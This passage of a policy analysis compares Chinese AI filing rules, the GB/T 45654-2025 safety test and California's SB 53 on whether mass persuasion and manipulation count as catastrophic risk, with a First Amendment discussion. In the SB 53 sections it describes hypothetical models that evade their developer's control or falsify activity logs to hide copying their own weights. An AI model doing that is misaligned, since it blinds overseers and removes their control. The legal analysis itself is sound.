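Officials also look for violations after launch. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The product total covers violations in general, so we can't tell from it how many products had skipped filing.

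### What the safety standard measures

The best guide to what providers have to check is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the standard is mainly for services that meet the public-opinion test and is meant to support their filing. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, but a company that wants officials to accept its filing has good reason to follow it.

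Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, health | 50 | 450 |
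| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose how to distribute the other 870. It could put them all into discrimination, or write more questions about national security because it expects officials to concentrate on that. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

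To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions with automated tools, such as keyword searches and classifiers. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% must pass in each test.

The standard applies this pass rate to all risks combined, so a model can pass despite doing badly on one of them. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, including the required minimum of 400 on core socialist values. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of those. A model could give forbidden answers to nearly half of the 200 and still pass if it answered everything else acceptably.

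The provider must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

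None of this measures persuasion. The output tests use questions from a bank and don't require long conversations, human participants or any measure of what people believed before and after. A chatbot could talk most of a million users into opposing a later retirement age through long, friendly conversations and still pass, as long as every answer was accurate and within the permitted limits. But a model that produces a separatist slogan has given a forbidden answer even if no reader would take it seriously.

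Some manipulative answers would still fail. If a companion chatbot told a depressed user that nobody else cared about them, an assessor could count the answer as a danger to mental health, which is in the fourth group. A false story about an election might count as "false and harmful information". In both cases the model would fail because of what it wrote, and its persuasiveness would not affect the mark.

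The standard's keyword rules also suggest that it is about content. Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. Weekly updates make sense if the list has to keep up with the news, since the names and events that officials find sensitive can change from week to week. A model's power to persuade would not normally change that often.

The translators question how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given China's fierce competition and rapid model releases. Even if perfectly enforced, the standard wouldn't measure influence. The CAC could learn that a model gives forbidden answers less than 1% of the time, but not whether it persuades people better than a newspaper columnist does.

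### Does China treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk?

Several Chinese documents treat influence over people as a danger in its own right. Those that come closest to treating it as a catastrophic risk are voluntary.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, includes a category of cognitive risks. One is that AI will strengthen "information cocoons", in which people mostly see what they already agree with. Another is cognitive warfare, such as using AI-written posts and automated accounts to change a population's values or interfere in another country. This is much closer to the EU's idea of manipulation than anything in the output tests.

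But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds the framework's discussion of catastrophic risk in its sections on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on loss of human control over AI. The framework, which covers nearly thirty risks, is not binding, but it could lead to binding rules fairly soon because Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into technical standards. Ten days after the framework's release, the responsible standards committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework proposes grading them by a system's level of intelligence, what it is used for and how widely it is used. If regulators applied that scheme to influence over public opinion, a model's capability would matter more than it does now.

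China's ethics-review rules go further in one respect, because they apply to research before any service is offered to the public. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures that require a second review by outside experts for seven kinds of research. One is the development of algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness. Others include creating new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment, and clinical research with brain implants. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI, which kept the entry on public opinion.

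The list seems to collect research that raises difficult ethical questions, whether the possible harm would affect a few people or a whole country. A trial of brain implants, for example, might involve only a dozen patients, so the list should not be read as a ranking of catastrophes. It does show that Chinese officials think the ability to guide opinion should be examined during development, an examination the Interim Measures do not require.

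On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued binding rules on manipulation for AI services that imitate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules took effect in July and ban emotional manipulation. The CAC's earlier draft described providers luring users into unreasonable decisions through misleading information or emotional traps. For example, a virtual girlfriend might threaten to leave unless the user buys her a gift. The rules also cover the security of these services from launch to shutdown and stop providers from passing users' conversations to others.

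This resembles the EU's ban on manipulative AI systems more than it does the Code of Practice. It mainly concerns harm to the user, who may be lonely, young or emotionally attached to the product. An ordinary assistant that doesn't present itself as a friend would probably fall outside it, even if it changed the political views of a large part of the population. The new category is also still small in the registry, with only one human-like service among the 133 that completed a national filing in September and October 2026.

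The Chinese document that most resembles the EU Code is a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy. It covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For these risks, it proposes red lines for outcomes that developers must never allow and yellow lines that give an early warning. When the laboratory tested a range of leading models, it placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation and none beyond a red line.

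A small group of Chinese researchers treats manipulation as a frontier risk, and some of them have tested for it. But a company can ignore their framework and still have its filing accepted.

### The official case

Chinese regulators justify the test mainly on grounds of national security, social order and the public interest, the purposes given in Article 1 of the 2018 provisions. The 2022 and 2023 rules add the rights of citizens and companies and the healthy development of the industry, and don't present these aims as competing. According to the safety standard's translators, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a regulator can use it for the danger a chatbot poses to a child as well as the danger a forum poses to the state.

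The case for scrutinising services that can mobilise people is clearest in a crisis. If a false rumour that a bank has run out of money reaches ten million people in an evening, many of them may queue outside its branches the next morning. Their withdrawals may drain the bank before officials have denied the rumour. On this view, a provider should have to show before launch that it can trace and stop such a rumour, because it built the channel and can act faster than anyone else.

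The same argument supports a test based on reach, and it is similar to the objection that the EU Code focuses too much on models and too little on how people use them. A Chinese official could fairly say that the public-opinion test applies where influence happens.

The rules also protect users. Under the 2022 rules, people can switch off personalised recommendations, and providers may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The 2022 rules also specifically protect older people from fraud, and Article 14 bans fake accounts, fake likes and the manipulation of trending lists to influence public opinion. The deep-synthesis rules require labels on generated content that could mislead the public. These provisions cover several practices that a European or American reader would also call manipulation.

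Officials also say they do not want to hold the industry back. Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives equal emphasis to development and security. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce its cost to companies. Filings have grown quickly since then, which suggests that the process has not kept many products off the market, although some companies may have given up before applying.

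### The case that the test protects political control

David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, argued when the 2018 provisions came out that their purpose was to make the internet safer for the government and the Communist Party. In his reading, the provisions treat the online population as the source of danger. China's leaders had repeatedly been forced to react to new services such as Weibo and WeChat only after these had changed public debate. The triggers for new technology and rapid growth would give them a warning the next time.

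The text supports him on several points. Providers must record their own users' identities and activity, and be ready to help authorities including the police and state security. Deep-synthesis services must follow the "correct political direction". Article 11 of the 2022 rules requires platforms to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on their front pages and trending lists, while Article 14 bans them from manipulating those lists to influence opinion. The two articles are much easier to reconcile if the aim is to decide who may exercise hidden influence than if it is to protect people from it. The test also places no limit on the state's own influence campaigns.

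Suppose parents learn that their school's canteen has been serving spoiled food, and they ask a chatbot to help them write to every other family and call a meeting outside the education office. Everything they write is true and nobody is tricked into coming, so an EU company would have some trouble calling this a distortion of anyone's beliefs. In China it still counts as social mobilisation, and the provider of the parents' group chat should have measures ready in case officials decide that it is getting out of control.

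Sheehan and Singer similarly describe control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers in a supplementary role. Zou, in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, uses more neutral language but also finds that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content.

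DigiChina's introduction to its translation of the 2018 provisions correctly says that they added no new legal bans on speech, and describes them as an increase in self-inspection. This doesn't answer Bandurski, because China already had broad bans on content, and a rule that makes companies better at enforcing those bans can reduce what people are able to say. The introduction also describes the potential for destabilising public opinion or mobilising the public as a key element in how the Chinese government defines cybersecurity.

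A better reply is that the system now protects people from many harms that have little to do with politics. Of the 31 risks in the safety standard, 23 are outside the group on core socialist values, and that group includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. A woman whose face appears in a fake video benefits from the rules on likeness and privacy, whatever the CAC's motives were. The limit on refusals also gives providers a reason not to block every question about politics or history.

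The standard's keyword requirements still show a political priority. A provider's keyword library must include at least 200 keywords for each risk in the core socialist values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other three groups. The core socialist values group therefore accounts for 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords required for particular risks, although it contains only eight of the 31 risks.

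The critics' explanation fits the public-opinion test better than its official purposes do. If the test were mainly meant to protect users from manipulation, it would depend on whether a service deceives or exploits people, and it doesn't. The criticism is less convincing for the rules on human-like AI. A government can fear protests and also want to stop companies from exploiting lonely people, and the ban on emotional manipulation would make sense even if China had no political censorship.

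The filing system could also be used for purposes other than the one it was built for. Bit Wise points out that officials who can test a product before launch and hold it back might one day use that power against other frontier risks. The CAC could add a persuasion test to the next version of the standard without a new law, though providers would then have to add human participants to a process that now consists mostly of checking answers. The results would show the CAC which Chinese models are best at changing people's minds, and a government that wants to guide public opinion could use that information to do so, as well as to limit the risk.

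## The Californian position: catastrophe means death, injury and property loss

The California State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 53 on 11 September 2025. Its staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), warned that chatbots posing as people could, at scale, undermine democratic institutions. The governor signed the bill 18 days later with a definition of catastrophic risk that does not cover persuasion.

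### What the definition requires

Section 22757.11(c) sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to harm on that scale. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

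- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Mass persuasion fits none of these. If a political consultant used a frontier model to hold private conversations with two million voters and changed the result of an election, nobody would have died or lost property. The model would have committed none of the listed crimes and would have done what its user wanted. The campaign would probably also have lasted for months, which makes it hard to call a single incident.

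A chatbot's influence can fall outside the definition even when people die as a result. If a chatbot persuaded diabetics to stop taking insulin, 200 of them might die in different cities over a year. That is four times the threshold, but the deaths wouldn't come from one incident, and bad medical advice isn't on the definition's list.

Financial harm from false beliefs is also hard to count under the act. The act covers intangible property, but section 22757.16 excludes losses in the value of equity. If a model spread a false rumour that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the shareholders' losses would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

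Persuasion could still contribute to one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. If a model escaped its developer's control and persuaded a crowd to carry out an attack that killed 60 people, the incident would probably count, but only because the model had escaped.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a general-purpose AI model, such as in a chemistry textbook. A persuasive conversation written for one particular voter isn't available elsewhere, so this exclusion doesn't cover it, but the conversation would still have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct to meet the definition.

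### The deception that does count

SB 53 covers deception when a model uses it to take property, a crime known as theft by false pretense. For example, an unsupervised AI agent might clone the voices of finance directors at several banks and trick their staff into transferring $1.5 billion in one afternoon. The risk counts because of the lost money, not because the staff were deceived. If a criminal gang had directed the agent throughout, the theft might fall outside this part of the definition, since the gang would arguably have been supervising it.

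Smaller frauds may not count even if they add up to a large sum. A model that took $2,000 from each of 600,000 pensioners would cause losses of $1.2 billion, but perhaps over many months. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a news organisation's record of the bill's versions, includes an earlier text that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which fits the pensioners' case well. The final text keeps only "single incident" and doesn't define it.

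The act also counts cases where a model deceives its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. This is one of four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report. The other three require that someone has already been harmed, either because a catastrophic risk has come about or because a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) has caused death or injury.

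For example, suppose a developer discovers that a model falsified its activity logs to hide that it was copying its own weights to another server. The developer would probably have to report this under SB 53. It would not have to report the same model for deceiving ten million voters about a candidate's record.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Much of the definition comes from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (June 2024), begins with an open letter from current and former AI company employees. The letter lists inequality, "manipulation and misinformation" and loss of control among the risks of AI. The staff mentioned only loss of control when they summarized what the bill would protect people from.

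| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding lost equity value |
| Crimes by a model | Serious or violent felonies | Any Penal Code offence that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
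| Other harms | Grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity | None | None |

The 2024 text had a catch-all for other grave harms, but they had to be comparable in severity to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. That requirement would have made it difficult, though not impossible, to argue that a manipulated election qualified.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the long extract that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and was not based on empirical evidence, but he did not object that its list of harms was too short.

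SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the March text would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but it lacked the reporting duties added later. Its list of crimes was far broader than the final one. The risk that a model would, with little human involvement, incite a riot that killed more than 100 people might have counted, because inciting a riot is a crime that requires intent. The March text still would not have covered a change in public opinion that led to no crime.

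After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to write the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025. In July, Wiener quoted the report's warning about "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" in a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The Legislature named the same three dangers in the act's findings. But the list predates the final report, since the March text already included weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

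The September staff analysis often quotes the report but quotes nothing from it about manipulating the public. It quotes a passage on AI systems that learn to deceive people to get around oversight. The staff used that passage to justify requiring companies to report on their internal use of models, where a system might cause problems long before its release.

The last round of amendments narrowed the bill further by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and adding the exclusions for public information and lost equity value. By then the definition contained no speech harms, and the staff described the changes as a response to opponents' concerns without connecting any of them with free speech.

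### A warning without an explanation

The September analysis discusses propaganda before cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research suggesting that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, particularly when they have personal information about the user. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit, in which researchers' bots posed as real people and tried to change users' minds on contentious topics. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement.

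The staff's discussion of persuasion isn't always careful. They write that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, but the article they cite is about bots in general, most of which don't converse with people. Still, the staff gave legislators a serious account of mass persuasion when they were considering a bill that did not cover it.

The staff defended the list of harms using the California Report's idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology made possible. They argued that a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making one. They said each kind of conduct on the list used to require expert knowledge.

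The staff did not apply this test to persuasion, and the result would have been debatable. People have spread propaganda for centuries without special expertise, and social media made it cheap long before ChatGPT. But holding a separate conversation with each of a million voters used to take thousands of canvassers. If chatbots can do this at least as well as people, as the staff's evidence suggests, the added risk could be large.

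A lack of evidence doesn't fully explain the omission either. Legislators included loss of human control over AI, even though the staff put it in the same group of unsettled risks as "widespread social harms caused by malicious actors."

The staff's written account quotes Wiener, the AI company Anthropic, which supported the bill, and business groups that wanted it changed. Neither the account nor anyone it quotes explains why speech harms were left out, and no one quoted asks for manipulation to be added. Someone may have discussed the choice at a hearing or in private. The First Amendment, which limits laws about speech, is an obvious possible reason, but legislators could also have wanted a short list for practical reasons.

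### New York's similar list

The September analysis compares SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state's legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. The staff found that the two bills defined risks and reportable incidents similarly. This suggests that New York's legislators had also left out mass persuasion, although the comparison doesn't mention it.

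The bills differed much more on enforcement. New York's legislators wanted companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. They also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first breach of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. A bill can therefore define harm narrowly and still set heavy penalties.

### The case for a short list

Investigators can count deaths and financial losses more easily than distorted beliefs. After an attack on a hospital network, coroners can establish how many patients died and accountants can estimate the damage. A company can also plan for these outcomes before it releases a model. SB 53 leaves some room for argument, for instance about when a model has "materially" contributed to a death, but it avoids the EU Code's problem of distinguishing persuasion from manipulation.

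The Attorney General can more easily enforce duties tied to a clearly defined harm. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If catastrophic risk included manipulation, a company might say that its model posed little danger to public debate, and the state would have to prove otherwise while researchers still disagreed about how to measure that danger. Business groups objected that the act could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. Their objection would have been stronger if the paperwork had concerned a harm with no agreed definition.

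A short list of harms may also have kept the bill's supporters together. They included Anthropic, trade unions, AI safety groups, Common Sense Media and the Parents Television and Media Council. These organisations could all oppose AI-assisted biological attacks without agreeing on which political messages are misleading. In July, the Assembly committee voted 10 to 0 for a version that already contained the main transparency duties.

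This argument about the coalition is plausible, but the letters don't prove it. Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, but did not say that its support depended on leaving out speech harms.

### The case for a wider one

The argument from clarity is weaker for SB 53 than it would be for a ban, because the act mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Legislators could have asked developers whether they test for mass persuasion, how they test and what they find, without requiring tests or deciding how much persuasion is too much.

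The staff quote a broader concern from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He fears that people's beliefs could come to depend almost entirely on which AI systems they talk to, and that mutual distrust would make it harder to cooperate, even on reducing AI's existential risks. If he is right, leaving persuasion out of SB 53 could also weaken protection against the physical disasters the law does cover. The Center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so this concern was familiar to people who worked for frontier AI legislation in California.

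The signatories of the open letter in the 2024 analysis wanted AI companies to be more open about risks including manipulation and misinformation. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the act. An engineer who discovered that a customer was using a model to manipulate an election would usually have to look to other laws for protection.

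The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also called the bill too narrow, but they meant that it covered too few companies. They pointed out that small developers can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their proposal would have applied the same list of harms to more developers.

The act provides no regular route for adding manipulation later. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers can publish persuasion tests voluntarily, but if they break a promise about manipulation, the Attorney General would probably struggle to enforce it under SB 53, because the act defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

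The narrow definition leaves cities and counties some room to regulate other harms. SB 53 overrides their rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not set its own requirements for testing models for biological weapons risks. It could apparently still require the same companies to report on manipulation, as long as the rule complied with the Constitution and other state and federal laws.

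## Does the First Amendment explain California's omission?

The list of harms in SB 53 largely dates from before the court rulings that might have led legislators to leave out manipulation for fear of losing in court. Since 2024, judges have blocked several Californian laws on false or harmful content by relying on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits what governments can do about speech.

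### What the First Amendment protects

US courts are most suspicious of laws that target speech because of what it communicates. A city can usually ban loudspeakers after midnight, for instance, but it would struggle to ban only loudspeaker messages about immigration. A content-based law like the second ban must pass a test called strict scrutiny, and few do. Judge Smith (2024) summarised the test in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive measure would work, the legislature must use it instead.

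The First Amendment also protects many lies. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military medals, which prosecutors had used against a Californian water board member who lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor. No single opinion had majority support, but the justices accepted that the government can still punish lies told to defraud someone. The EU's definition of manipulation can cover political messages made up of true statements, and the US government would find it even harder to restrict those than to punish a lie about a medal.

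A legislature also can't remove manipulation from the First Amendment's protection by declaring it harmful. Smith cites Supreme Court rulings under which a new restriction on content needs persuasive evidence of a long tradition of banning that kind of speech. There is such a tradition for fraud and defamation, but not for winning votes by playing on people's fears.

Most of SB 53's duties require companies to publish or report something, and forcing someone to speak raises the same constitutional problem as silencing them. But when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, the government needs little more than a reasonable justification. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), for example, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn clients that they might still owe costs.

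The Supreme Court limited this exception in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had ordered licensed clinics that opposed abortion to display a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the looser test because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. A developer's disclosure about AI manipulation would fairly easily count as information about its own product, but it is much less clear whether the subject would count as uncontroversial.

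### Rulings on misinformation reports and election deepfakes

The case closest to a hypothetical manipulation clause in SB 53 concerned social media. AB 587, a 2022 California law, required platforms with at least $100 million in revenue to report to the Attorney General twice a year. They had to state whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, count the posts they had flagged in each category, and explain what they had done about them. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

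X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued over the law in September 2023, and the trial judge refused to block it that December. Daily Journal's *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues* explains that he considered the required reports factual because companies only had to identify policies they already had.

The Ninth Circuit reversed this decision in September 2024. Judge Smith wrote that a company has to reveal its opinion on a politically charged subject to say whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation. The state replied that no company had to adopt a definition, but the court reasoned that a company without one would also reveal a view, and critics would attack it for moderating too little. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law required more extensive reports than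 California needed to inform consumers.

Smith suggested less intrusive options, such as disclosing whether a company moderates a category without defining it, or publishing a sample of removed posts. But he declined to say whether these would be constitutional. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Goldman asked whether options that might also be unconstitutional are really alternatives. The state hadn't argued that AB 587 could survive strict scrutiny, so the opinion doesn't show whether a better-defended law would survive. In February 2025 California settled with X and gave up the disputed parts.

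Kohls v. Bonta concerned two laws that California enacted in September 2024 against deceptive election content. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). AB 2839 banned distributing deceptive AI-generated political material in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued on the day the governor signed the laws. X, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble brought their own challenges.

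Both laws lost in court, but for different reasons. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez struck down all of AB 2655 on 5 August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for most content their users create. The state then agreed not to enforce it against online services, so Mendez never decided whether the law violated the First Amendment.

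In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds, granting the plaintiffs summary judgment and so deciding the case without a trial. He accepted that deepfakes arguably put elections at serious risk, but held that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). He had already blocked most of the law in October 2024, about two weeks after it was enacted. In August 2026, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), an article republished by Kohls's lawyers, still listed both laws as permanently struck down.

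A ban on deepfakes punishes people for what they publish, so it is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than anything in SB 53. X Corp. is a more awkward precedent for SB 53 than a ruling against such a ban, because the law it concerned, AB 587, only required reports.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

These cases involved people's posts and videos. If text written by an AI model isn't speech in the constitutional sense, California would have much more freedom to regulate it.

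The Supreme Court has not decided the question. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), it considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, but it sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection applies if a company leaves the choice to an AI model, since it isn't obvious that any human has made an expressive choice.

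Garcia v. Character Technologies was the first case in which a judge considered whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued after he killed himself, blaming his death on his conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, among other things, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that she found the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

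The ruling was narrow. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was only "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. A state that wanted to limit what chatbots tell adults about politics would therefore still have to address those adults' rights. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

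Free-speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and adjust a model to give the answers they want. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and warns that treating it as conduct would let the government decide which answers a model may give. This argument is strong when applied to manipulation, because an official who could ban manipulative answers about taxes would have to decide which arguments about taxes are manipulative.

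Two Californian rulings in 2026 were more favourable to regulation. In June a state judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge distinguished a platform's design from its content and found that Moody had not addressed liability for design. In August federal judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw such a feed as a mirror of the user's interests, not an expression of the platform's own views.

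EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the state, welcomed Davila's decision. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, objected that the ruling protects a platform's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. Davila was deciding only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, and the companies that lost the June case expect to win on appeal.

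Neither ruling fits a persuasive chatbot well. A feed that shows more football videos to a football fan might only reflect the user's preferences, but a chatbot writes new sentences, which somebody may be able to claim as speech. Design is also hard to separate from content when the persuasive technique consists of words. A state could probably limit how often a companion app sends notifications, regardless of their content, but it would have to regulate content to stop the app from telling a lonely user that nobody else understands them.

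### An SB 53 that listed manipulation

If the Legislature had included the strategic distortion of a large population's beliefs in its definition of catastrophic risk, without requiring any deaths or property loss, large developers would have had to set thresholds and publish assessments for manipulation too. If a developer had sued, the main dispute would probably have been whether the state was compelling it to express an opinion or to disclose information about its product.

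The developer's best argument would rely on X Corp. To assess manipulation, a company has to decide what counts as manipulation. If it counts appeals to the fear of crime but not appeals to the fear of climate change, it has taken a political position, and the state is making it publish that position. Letting the company choose its own threshold wouldn't help the state, because California made much the same point about the definitions in AB 587 and lost. Critics could accuse the company of either censorship or endangering democracy, whatever threshold it chose.

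The developer could add that the science is unsettled. In National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, largely because most regulators disagreed that it caused cancer. A company that doubts whether chatbots can change elections could similarly object to publishing its results under the heading of catastrophic risk.

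The state would reply that a developer is describing its own product, not judging other people's posts. If 2,000 adults discussed a tax proposal with a model in a test, and their average support rose by six points on a 100-point scale, the developer would be reporting a measurement rather than an opinion, even if it disliked the result. Smith treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech and distinguished AB 587 from the Texas and Florida disclosure rules, which didn't single out controversial topics. On that reasoning, a requirement to publish a model's measured effect on users' views would be legally safer than one to report on "disinformation".

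Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, partly to win customers' trust. Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices SB 53 would require. California can therefore argue more strongly that developers have an economic reason to make these disclosures than it could for AB 587's reports, which nobody would have written to attract users. But the argument isn't conclusive, because a system card does much more than propose a sale.

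SB 53 already requires companies to publish assessments of whether AI could escape human control, a risk that experts dispute and a developer might regard as science fiction. If a court accepted those disclosures, it would need a reason to reject similar ones about manipulation. It could distinguish scientific disputes from political ones, since an assessment of whether a model can help make a virus doesn't usually reveal the company's opinion of a political candidate.

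I would expect the wording to decide the case, so the outcome could differ sharply between versions of the amendment.

 

| Duty added to SB 53 | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the company defines manipulation and how much it will tolerate | The reports in X Corp. | Strict scrutiny, and probably defeat |
| Publish the results of a specified test of the model's effect on users' views | Factual product disclosures under Zauderer | A reasonable chance of survival |
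| Send those results to the state in confidence | Product disclosures, without the public pressure that troubled the court in X Corp. | Somewhat safer, but still compelled speech |
| Withhold any model that persuades people too well | The ban in Kohls | Very likely defeat, if a model's output is speech |

The two middle options would give the state useful information without an official definition of manipulation, and would require less of companies than the EU Code does.

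### Manipulation laws that did pass

Legislators in California and elsewhere have regulated some kinds of manipulation despite the First Amendment. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing that its bot is a bot, and the law doesn't then limit how persuasive the bot can be.

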